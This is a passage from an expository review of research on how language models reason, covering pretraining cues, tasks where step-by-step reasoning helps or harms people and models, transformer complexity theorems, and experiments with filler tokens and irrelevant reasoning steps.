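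Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied how the opening of an answer affects the performance of Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public. In a late stage of its pretraining, 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". When the researchers began the model's answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Apparently, much of what reinforcement learning added here was a habit of starting answers in the right way, and the model could already continue from there.

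They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that training data and repeated that stage of training. Answers that began with "Chicken" were correct 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent without the edit. Given the same opening, the model trained without the edit responded to a factorisation problem by inventing one about chicken nuggets. The word therefore works because it is associated with recorded reasoning, and its usual meaning contributes very little. In other contexts, the edited model still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food.

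Worked steps can help even when they aren't in a natural language. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, built a tiny world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Its facts are like "Anna's manager is Bela" and "Bela's landlord is Carl", and the model has to combine them to find, for instance, the landlord of Anna's manager. It saw every fact singly but only some of them inside worked chains. On new chains that used the remaining facts, models trained on a mixture of single facts and worked chains did better than models trained on either alone. The best mixture generally contained more single facts when the chains were longer. Huang and colleagues also describe work by Akter and colleagues, who found that reasoning examples help more when a model gets them during pretraining than when it first gets them later.

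Artificial reasoning problems can also improve an LLM that has already been trained. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on logic problems raised a model's average score on ordinary benchmarks, which started at 49.39 per cent. Problems that used only "if … then" added 0.49 points, while problems of the same reasoning depth in a richer logic, which could also express ideas like "all" and "some", added 8.10. Rothschild attributes little of what LLMs learn from language to its expressive power. This result suggests that expressive power does matter in practice problems, at least for a model that has already learned a language.

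### Code as a test case

Computer code is compact and consists largely of exact procedures, so it has long been considered a possible source of LLMs' reasoning. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) recounts Fu and Khot's 2022 speculation that code partly explained the improvement from one series of GPT-3 models to the next. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) describes a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code. It beat a model of the same size trained only on text, and even one with 13 billion parameters, on most of the reasoning tasks, few of which involved code. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on code also improved its later mathematical reasoning.

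These results count against the idea that ordinary prose is the only useful training text. They give little evidence about whether format or content produces the benefit, because code has both a compact format and step-by-step procedures. Code also contains natural language, in comments and in names like "total_price". The benefit may also depend on when the model trains on code. Stern and colleagues included code among their first stages, and it did not significantly improve the prediction of text when it used computing that would otherwise have gone to text.

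### Seeing without captions

Researchers can remove language more completely when training vision models. The image-only networks mentioned earlier come from a study by Fan and colleagues (2025), which Xie and Alanwar cite. These networks match or beat the caption-trained CLIP at answering questions about pictures. Some of the questions require reading text in an image or understanding a chart, where captions might seem most useful. The image-only networks were also still improving at 7 billion parameters, a size at which CLIP had stopped improving.

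A network therefore doesn't need captions to learn what is in a picture. This does little to undermine Rothschild, who accepts that people learn to pick out objects largely without words, but it counts against the broader idea that labels are what make a system's categories useful. Fan and colleagues' result concerns networks trained at large scale, so captions may still help a network that has seen few images, as names help people who have seen only a few examples of a category.

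### Giving words to a system that already acts

Children can already see and act when they learn language, and none of these experiments adds language to a system in that order. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, proposes building AI systems that way. An LLM by itself lacks lasting memories, stable goals and a single point of view, and Buckner thinks it is a mistake to look for general intelligence there. It could instead supply inner speech for a larger system whose other parts see, remember and act. Because an LLM produces one word at a time, in a vocabulary that people have found useful, its output could keep the system on a plan and coordinate the other parts, much as Clark says inner speech does for a person.

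Buckner's examples include a Google robot system called Inner Monologue. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action worked, and an LLM reads both and writes the next step. When asked to put blocks into bowls of a different colour, the system wrote which block should go where, then checked off each move. When it received a hint that a block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one. Another example, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. It writes small programs for skills such as mining coal, stores the ones that work and combines them in later plans.

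Voyager and Inner Monologue show that written plans can guide action, but they are weak evidence that language improves a mind that lacked it. Voyager receives its location and possessions as text and gets no visual input from the game. In Inner Monologue, the LLM does most of the planning, so it seems more like the thinker than like inner speech. Neither example includes a comparison with a similar system that learned to plan without words. Buckner also leaves open whether the other components could interpret the LLM's sentences well enough to use them. He treats inner speech as one strategy among several, since people who report little of it can still reason.

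OpenVLA-OFT is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated robot arm. Xie and Alanwar tested whether it uses the instruction. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. In another set, each target object came with its own arrangement of other objects, so the scene alone identified the task. Xie and Alanwar kept each scene the same but replaced its instruction with one for a different task that was possible there.

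When only the instruction had identified the task in training, the robot followed the new instruction on 97 per cent of trials. When the scene had identified the task, it followed the new instruction on 0 to 1 per cent of trials and almost always carried on with the old task. Replacing the instruction with gibberish barely changed its success in those scenes. The robot acted on what it saw, like the child in Wittgenstein's example who reaches for the pyramid because the third block is in place, whatever the bricklayer says.

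The result was less extreme in π0.5, a robot program with different training. In the scenes that revealed the task, it followed the swapped instruction on 28 per cent of trials, did the scene's usual task on 30 per cent and completed neither on 42 per cent. Training therefore affects how completely a robot ignores words it doesn't need.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make words unnecessary. They retrained the first program on the scenes with ten possible goals, adding a coloured square to the corner of every image to show the correct task. They expected the robot to start relying on the square, but it still followed a swapped instruction on 92 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent without the squares. It seems never to have learned what the squares meant. The program could already use instructions before this training, so it had little to gain from a second cue.

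## Tasks in which step-by-step thinking helps or harms people and models

If a model's chain of thought resembles verbal thinking in people, it should help and harm performance on the same tasks that verbal thinking does. The harmful cases are the better test, because almost any theory predicts that writing out the steps helps with long sums. There is no obvious reason why it should make a model worse at matching faces, unless the model shares some limitation with people.

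Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, searched the psychology literature for tasks that people do worse when they think in words. They expect a chain of thought to harm a model on such a task if the limitation that hurts people also applies to the model. If people choose badly because deliberation overloads their memory, for example, that limitation doesn't apply to a model, because it can reread everything in its input.

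They chose six tasks on which verbal thinking harms people and gave each to several models from 2024, telling the models either to answer at once or to reason first. In the table, the logic scores come from the largest of three sets of sentences, and the scores for flats come from the problems with the clearest best choice.

| Task | GPT-4o answering at once | GPT-4o reasoning first | Models that did worse after reasoning |
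|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 87.5% | 64.4% | 7 of 8 |
| Matching faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 6 of 6 |
| Categories with exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes | 3 of 3 |
| Logical inconsistency | 53.2% | 93.9% | 2 of 5 |
| Tilted glasses | 38% | 40% | 3 of 5 |
| Choosing a flat | 80% | 87% | 1 of 4 |

### A false rule about strings of letters

An artificial grammar is a set of points joined by lettered arrows. Any route from start to finish spells a valid string. Liu and colleagues made 100 grammars and 4,400 questions. Each question shows 15 valid strings and asks whether another string follows the same rules. Half of the new strings are valid, and the others have one wrong letter. People can become good at judging such strings without being able to explain how, and some studies find that telling them to look for rules makes them worse.

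In one question, the valid strings were:

- seven letters: FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, DZGBDMR, DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, FDMUXDC
- six letters: DGUMQR, FDQXDC, FDMQQR, DGQQUC, FDMUMR
- five letters: FDXDC, DGBDC, DGQQR, DZZGR

GPT-4o saw the 15 strings in mixed order and had to judge whether a new string, DGBDQC, was valid, which it is. The model began its reasoning by stating that every string has seven letters, though only six of the 15 do. It then checked the new string letter by letter and found each letter acceptable, but its false rule about length led it to reject the string for having only six letters.

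Pairs of adjacent letters are a better clue. DGBDQC contains the pairs DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC, and all five occur in the examples. Replacing the B with an X would create GX, which occurs in none of them. Familiar pairs don't prove that a string is valid, but a wrong letter often creates an unfamiliar pair. A network can respond to such regularities without an explicit rule.

However, a badly chosen rule can't be the whole problem, because GPT-4o still scored only 68.4 per cent when the researchers told it to use letter pairs in its reasoning. It may have trouble applying any rule to letters, since it reads text in tokens that can contain several letters. People who do worse after looking for rules presumably don't have this difficulty.

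The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 points, on a subset of 440 questions. This is the gap between OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, and GPT-4o answering immediately, so some of it may come from other differences between the two models. The 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence of the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its score rising slightly from 65.9 to 67.7 per cent.

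*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports a similar split in a task that requires inferring which pattern some data follow. GPT-4o was right 9.0 per cent of the time after writing out its reasoning, compared with 6.25 per cent expected from guessing. Its next-token probabilities favoured the right answer 21.4 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model can pick up a pattern without identifying it in its written reasoning, although the test used only one prompt template.

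### Faces that words describe badly

Describing a face can make it harder to recognise later, an effect that psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In the original experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later spent five minutes either describing the robber or doing something unrelated. Only 38 per cent of those who described him could pick him out of a line-up, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

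Many laboratories have since repeated the experiment in a registered replication, for which researchers fix the method and analysis in advance. Recognition fell by 16 points when people described the robber 20 minutes after the video, as in the original experiment, but by only 4 when they described him straight after it. Xie and Alanwar therefore treat the effect as real but dependent on timing. That dependence makes it hard to predict from the effect how models will behave, because a 20-minute wait has no obvious counterpart in a model.

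Liu and colleagues showed models a face and asked which of five other faces belonged to the same person. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description of age, sex, race, hair and eye colour. Across 500 problems, all six models did worse when they reasoned first, and five of the drops were statistically significant. Two of the models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so their results mean little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.8 per cent without reasoning and 94.8 per cent with it.

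Liu and colleagues attribute the human effect to people recognising a face mostly by the arrangement of its features but describing the features one at a time. If models fail for the same reason, reasoning should do less harm when the faces are easy to tell apart in words. On 100 such problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 32 per cent with reasoning, more than twice the drop it had shown with lookalikes. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is general, but it seems to count against their explanation, because in people overshadowing does not extend to things that are easy to put into words. The model also has the pictures in its input the whole time, so there is no fading memory for its description to distort.

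### Rules with exceptions

In the third task that showed harm, a model sorts ten vehicles into two classes. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers or in jungles, predicts the class of about eight of them. Each vehicle has a unique licence plate, so a model that looks up the plate can get all ten right. The model sees the correct answer after each guess and goes through the list up to 15 times.

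GPT-4o needed 331 per cent more passes through a list of vehicles to learn their labels when it reasoned before each guess. On many lists it never learned all the labels, and after 15 passes it still labelled only about eight vehicles correctly, the number that fit the general rule. People who have to explain why things belong to a category make much the same mistake, because explaining leads them to favour broad rules and see the exceptions as noise.

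This is the most convincing of the three parallels because both the direction of the effect and the pattern of errors match. The harm disappeared when the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore the other features and check whether it had seen the same plate before. It then learned every list by the second pass, with or without reasoning. Writing out steps therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning exceptions, but without that instruction, GPT-4o used the steps to look for a general rule.

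### Tasks where the human limit does not carry over

The logic task uses pairs of statements such as "If Ann is at home, then the light is always on" and "Ann is at home, but the light is not on". People who first try to explain how both could be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Liu and colleagues point out that these people had no training in logic, whereas models have learned from a lot of text about logic and can apply it as they write. This explanation fits GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from near chance to 94 per cent after reasoning, but it fits Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro less well, because both did slightly worse after reasoning and presumably learned from similar text.

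In the glass-tilting task, one glass contains water, and the task is to judge how full a second, empty glass should be for the water in both to reach the rim at the same tilt. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they think it through in words. Liu and colleagues argue that because models have never poured water, they have no physical intuition that reasoning in words could displace. The models scored between 31 and 42 per cent on questions with four options, and reasoning made no significant difference. This result is consistent with that explanation, but the task may also have been too hard for these models with or without reasoning.

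For the last task, people had seen 48 statements about four flats, with four seconds for each statement. Those who then deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted. Models received 80 statements about each flat and could reread them. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81 to 95 per cent when one flat was clearly best. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

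However, the new version of the task also favours written reasoning because the models were mostly doing addition, which is easier with written working whether or not memory is limited. The researchers defined the best flat by adding up ratings of its features, and the prompt told the model how much the tenant liked each feature.

### Whether the human cases beat a random choice of tasks

Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 100,000 random samples of 50, drawn from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought. No sample had a larger average drop in performance than theirs, and only 11 had at least as many drops. Looking at where step-by-step thinking harms people therefore seems to be a better way to find tasks where it harms models than choosing tasks at random.

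The test overstates how certain this is because it treats the 50 results as independent. They come from only six tasks, and models trained on similar text are likely to fail at similar things. The human record correctly predicted consistent harm in three of the six tasks.

The second condition is supposed to account for the other three tasks, but it is easy to apply with hindsight. When a task shows no harm, a researcher can nearly always find some difference between people and models to explain it. Liu and colleagues state their expectations before their results, but they also present those expectations as explanations of the results. They accept that adapting the tasks for models may have removed the effect. The heuristic would be more useful if researchers recorded, before testing, whether they thought the human constraint applied to models.

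### The same word puzzles for people and models

Comparisons are easier to interpret when people and models do the same task. In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues gave people and models puzzles that combine two analogies. One puzzle lists "library" and "story", then "building" and "book", then "stable" and "layer", and the solver has to supply the last two words. A library holds books as a stable holds horses, and a building has stories (floors) as a cake has layers, so the answer is "horse" and "cake". The puzzle is difficult because "library" also goes naturally with "building", and "story" with "book".

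The researchers measured this interference from the similarity, s, between words:

interference = s(a₁, b₂) + s(a₂, b₁) − s(a₁, b₁) − s(a₂, b₂)

Here a₁ and b₁ belong to one analogy, and a₂ and b₂ to the other. Suppose the similarities are 0.5 for library–building, 0.7 for story–book, 0.6 for library–book and 0.2 for story–building. The interference is then 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A positive score means the wrong pairs look more alike than the right ones.

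In two experiments, with 26 and 54 participants, people were slower and less accurate on puzzles with high interference. The three Llama models that were good at single analogies also did worse on these puzzles.

Thinking in steps did not clearly help people or models. Some participants could press keys to colour the possible pairs or to see one analogy at a time. They took longer than people without these options but were no more accurate. Those who spent more time viewing the correct pairs did better, but this may be because people look longer at an answer they have already worked out. The models did significantly worse when the researchers told them to write out both possible pairings before answering. Russin and colleagues call their chain-of-thought results inconclusive.

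Step-by-step thinking was more useful when an analogy connected distant subjects, as in "caffeine is to drug as rose is to flower". People and models both find such analogies harder than ones within a single subject. Writing out the relation first tended to help the models, although one of the five performed worse.

To find out why, the researchers trained a small network on artificial analogies between two groups of symbols. When fewer than one in a thousand examples combined the groups, the network had trouble with new analogies that combined them. It could solve them if it first wrote a symbol for the relation. Each step was familiar from training even though the combination was rare. Mathematics has the same structure, with a few common steps and an enormous number of possible problems. There is therefore reason to expect a chain of thought to help in mathematics, whether or not it resembles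 human inner speech.

### Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026

Developers now train models to reason at length, so the results from 2024 may no longer hold. The grammar result is especially doubtful for current leading models, which have become good at inferring rules from a few examples in ARC puzzles. But reasoning can still do harm. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that accuracy often rises with the length of a model's reasoning and then falls. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) examines short chains of thought that worsen answers to spatial questions about images. The more detailed 2026 evidence comes from tasks outside Liu's six, so it doesn't show that reasoning still does harm on those six.

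The largest of these studies is about implied meaning. Someone who says "some students passed" usually implies that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if all of them had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how much a model reasoned before interpreting such sentences. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or", or both words. GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" about 21 percentage points less often at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Four of the open models and DeepSeek-V4 showed the opposite effect.

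Reasoning improved other kinds of interpretation, so more of it doesn't always make models worse at understanding speakers. For example, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, became 17.5 points more accurate at understanding indirect answers to questions.

Human studies leave it unclear whether more reasoning should make a model read "some" as "not all" more often. People who reject "some elephants are mammals" take longer to answer, and they reject it less often under time pressure. If "not all" takes effort to infer, more reasoning should produce that reading more often. Another theory holds that listeners assume "not all" by default and drop it if they check the literal meaning, which predicts the opposite. Which theory fits Qwen3-8B depends on how long it reasons. With a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, it chose "not all" more often than with none, but with about a thousand tokens it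 chose that reading less often.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests a prediction taken directly from the grammar result. Apsel and Jones start from the premise that people absorb stereotypes partly from which words and things occur together, much as they learn an artificial grammar. If reasoning disrupts this kind of learned association, it should reduce bias. In the test, a model attached one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", to each word in a list about careers and families. A score of 1 means that every choice fitted the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

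With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, and the score fell from 0.41 for GPT-4.1 to 0.13 for o3. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

The researchers then tested words with no social content. "Cause" usually appears with bad things and "restore" with good ones, although people rate both words as neutral. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models, so the human parallel failed here after correctly predicting the result for stereotypes. If reasoning disrupted learned associations in general, it should have weakened these as well as the stereotypes. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that some models apply values from their later training as they reason, which would affect stereotypes but not words like "restore".

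The harm seems more serious in tests of understanding other people's beliefs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stories with questions about what one character thinks another believes, with up to four layers of belief. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. But models that don't normally reason at length scored higher when asked to think step by step, with DeepSeek-V3 rising from 66.5 to 72.3 per cent.

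Some of the apparent harm may come from the test's limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever the model's settings allowed. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would cut off English text. A model that is cut off before answering gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. Such cut-offs would also help explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning on such tasks.

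The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), researchers removed the written reasoning from two versions of Gemini on the same tasks. The smaller version, Flash, sometimes did much better without it, while Pro consistently did worse. We can't predict this difference from a list of tasks that are hard for people.

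### The same failure for different reasons

When people and models fail in the same way, the cause can be the task itself. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with gravity, but they fly in different ways. Similarly, a short list of rules may be a poor summary of an artificial grammar whether a person or a model writes it. Both could then do worse after stating rules, even if they reach their answers by different procedures.

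Some evidence suggests that the procedures differ. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A person counting letters has no such trouble with 29. The false rule about seven-letter strings was also a counting error, so part of GPT-4o's failure with grammars may have a cause that people don't share.

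Long reasoning can also fail without any conflict between words and intuition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses two explanations: the accumulation of small errors and limits on how much earlier text a model can attend to. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 20 steps is correct 82 per cent of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 37 per cent. The same arithmetic would apply to steps written in computer code or an invented notation.

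Studies of people are therefore useful for finding tasks where step-by-step thinking might harm models, but matching scores are weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism. Changing the supposed cause in both would give better evidence. In the vehicle task, researchers could tell people to check licence plates, as GPT-4o was told, and see whether this also removes the harm from explaining. In the face task, they could give people and models the same lookalikes and the same easily described faces. If describing faces harmed people's performance only on the lookalikes but harmed models' performance on both, people and models would be failing for different reasons.

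## Whether the words in a model's reasoning do the work

When a model answers better after writing out its steps, the sentences may contain something it needs, such as a subtotal or the name of a city. Or the model may benefit only because each extra token gives the network another round of computation. In that case, a row of dots should sometimes help as much as a sentence.

### How a written step adds computation

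Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token enters the bottom layer as a vector. Each layer updates that vector and can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens from one layer below. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of computation before it picks the next token, however hard the question is. A longer question gives the model more vectors to process in parallel, but no more layers.

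In a 60-layer model, results only move upwards through the layers. If the model works out a subtotal at layer 50, later tokens can use it only from layer 51 onwards, which leaves ten layers for everything that depends on it. Once the model writes the subtotal as "42", it becomes input to the first layer, and the next token has all 60 layers to build on it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying a computation's state from one cycle to the next, and distinguishes this function from what the text means to a reader. Each token carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the vector it came from contains thousands of numbers.

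Tracking cups shows why this matters. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time:

- start: A B C D E
- swap the first and third: C B A D E
- swap the third and fourth: C B D A E
- swap the first and fourth: A B D C E
- swap the second and third: A D B C E

The order matters, since the same swaps in reverse end with A C D B E. If a model writes the row after every swap, each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so a few layers are enough however long the game is. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs, which takes four rounds for 16 swaps and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

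### What the theorems say

Earlier work had shown that transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes with the number of intermediate steps.

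| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | At least all regular languages, which include the cup problem |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as theorists generally assume, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for inputs of every length without writing out intermediate steps. The limits in the table apply to transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design.

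Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that each number has a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. Without reasoning steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class without majority gates. It can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T steps, a transformer can run any circuit of T gates by writing one gate's output at each step. Very short chains add nothing, because ten yes-or-no steps allow only 1,024 different chains, which a network could check in parallel.

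These theorems show that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, but they don't show that training will find them. In practice, small networks behave much as the theory predicts. When Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five items, those with written steps could solve the task, while those without mostly got about 20 per cent right, the rate expected from guessing one position in five.

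None of the proofs requires the tokens to be words. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), they typically use tokens to store the state and memory tape of a simple computer, so rows of letters like those above would be enough.

### Erasing the steps

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory with the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote the running result were always right, even with 128 rearrangements in a row. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

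Erasing the notes is a harsh test for a network that has learned to rely on them. Networks trained without notes are a fairer test of what one pass can do. They could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The number of rearrangements a network can follow in one pass is therefore limited, but a deep model may not reach that limit on everyday problems.

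He and colleagues also gave the puzzle in ordinary words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It answered correctly 62 per cent of the time with four moves and 29 per cent with eight. When filler replaced the reasoning, neither Qwen3-32B nor the smaller Qwen3 models scored above 3 per cent.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the finished reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. These losses overstate how much each sentence contributes, because a finished chain usually includes the answer, which the filler also erases. On another contest, Qwen3-32B scored 33 per cent with only the first half of its reasoning, and in 38 per cent of cases that half already contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences hardly mattered, presumably because the model could still find the one with the answer. The shuffling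 test does not show whether the order mattered when the model was writing them.

### Joining facts learned apart

A question like "What is the climate of France's capital?" needs only two steps, so depth is a poor explanation for why writing them out helps. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) look instead at how training text is arranged. A page about France names the capital and a page about Paris describes the weather, but few pages connect France with the weather in its capital. A model may therefore learn both links well but the combination badly. If it writes "Paris", it can use one link and then the other.

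Suppose A and C rarely appear together, but B often appears with each of them. If A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

The sum is over the possible values of B. Suppose a wet spring leads to a good harvest 90 per cent of the time, and prices fall after 80 per cent of good harvests and 10 per cent of bad ones. The chance that prices fall after a wet spring is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. Someone could calculate this without seeing rainfall and prices in the same record.

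Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from each world. Each sample showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models predicted one member of such a pair from the other more accurately when they first wrote values for variables in between. The models did about as well when they chose these variables themselves as when the researchers chose the best ones.

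Reasoning through irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit didn't come from extra tokens alone. Steps also made little difference when the samples showed nearly every variable at once, or when the variables in a cluster had little influence on one another. A model that learned from local clusters and then reasoned in steps needed less than a third as much training as a model that predicted equally well without steps, even though the second model was trained on all the variables, including the test pairs.

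This explanation for chain of thought applies more easily to people than the others do. A person also learns from what happens near her and has to connect events she has never seen together. But the variables in the experiment had names like "X42", so the explanation doesn't require natural language, though it does require a step that identifies the right link, which a dot can't do.

### Dots in place of words

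Dots can still help with some problems. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to detect whether a list contains three numbers whose digits, added place by place, give sums that all end in zero. The numbers 27, 41 and 42 qualify, because 2 + 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 + 2 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, models that produced a row of dots before answering scored 100 per cent, while those that answered at once scored 66 per cent, close to guessing.

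Each dot gives the network another column of vectors in which to add up a different pair, and later layers can check for a third item that completes it. This works because the pairs don't depend on one another. But each dot is fixed in advance, so writing it carries no result back to the first layer. Dots therefore add parallel computation without adding sequential steps, and the model still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

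The dots were also hard for the models to use. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. To benefit from the dots, models also had to be trained on written solutions to the same problems, and only solutions that handled the pairs independently helped. Most worked solutions in ordinary text don't do this, because each line builds on the one before.

Some large models can use filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler such as dots, counting or the alphabet between a question and its answer. With filler, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, rose from 31 to 61 per cent on short systems of equations. It rose from 54 to 72 per cent on sums that add a given number to one recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, but only from 21 to 24 per cent on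 sums of two recalled facts.

The researchers could read the intermediate values from the vectors above the filler. When they copied these vectors from one question into another, the model gave the first question's answer up to 13 per cent of the time, and that answer usually became much more likely even when the model didn't give it. So the model was calculating over the filler. But the values formed in the same order, layer by layer, as when it answered immediately, whereas with written steps each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give the usual one-pass calculation more room rather than add a further step.

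### Steps that are wrong or irrelevant

If a model follows the meaning of its written steps, training it on the wrong steps should harm it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with transformers of 500 million parameters trained to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program had explored it, and the correct path. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the record from a different maze. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

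The result is striking, but this task may depend unusually little on the record. The answer is a list of moves that the model writes one at a time, so even if the record is useless, the model can build each move on the ones it has already written.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the answer was a single number. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on artificial word problems with up to 15 operations, in a format that let a program check every step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

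| Steps used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Lightly shuffled (10%) | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| More heavily shuffled (30%) | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The average of 81.7 per cent understates the harm irrelevant steps do on long problems, because short problems account for most of it. Models that learned from irrelevant steps solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but at 15 operations they scored close to what always answering zero would score. Evidently they needed useful steps only for long calculations.

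Light shuffling did no harm, although none of the shuffled text passed the checks. Presumably the text still contained the intermediate results, and the models had learned where to find them. He and colleagues found that completely shuffling the tokens of a finished chain did as much harm as erasing it, but their models had never trained on shuffled text.

Written steps can also be useful without being a valid argument. Even when models were trained only on correct steps, 31.6 per cent of their correct answers to the hardest problems came with a faulty derivation. More than half of these derivations had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

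### Content and length

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked whether longer reasoning helps when the plan stays the same. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate across 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more accurate across five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

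Where longer responses did better, the extra text was more likely to contain checks, such as putting the answer back into the original equation. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference. In another experiment, six models read concise solutions padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher when the models read fuller solutions of about the same length as the padded ones.

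Wang and Reid relied on other LLMs to judge whether two responses followed the same plan, though a second judge gave similar results. More importantly, both responses in a pair already contained the steps the problem needed, so the comparison shows that surplus tokens are mostly useless but not whether the necessary steps help through their content or by adding depth.

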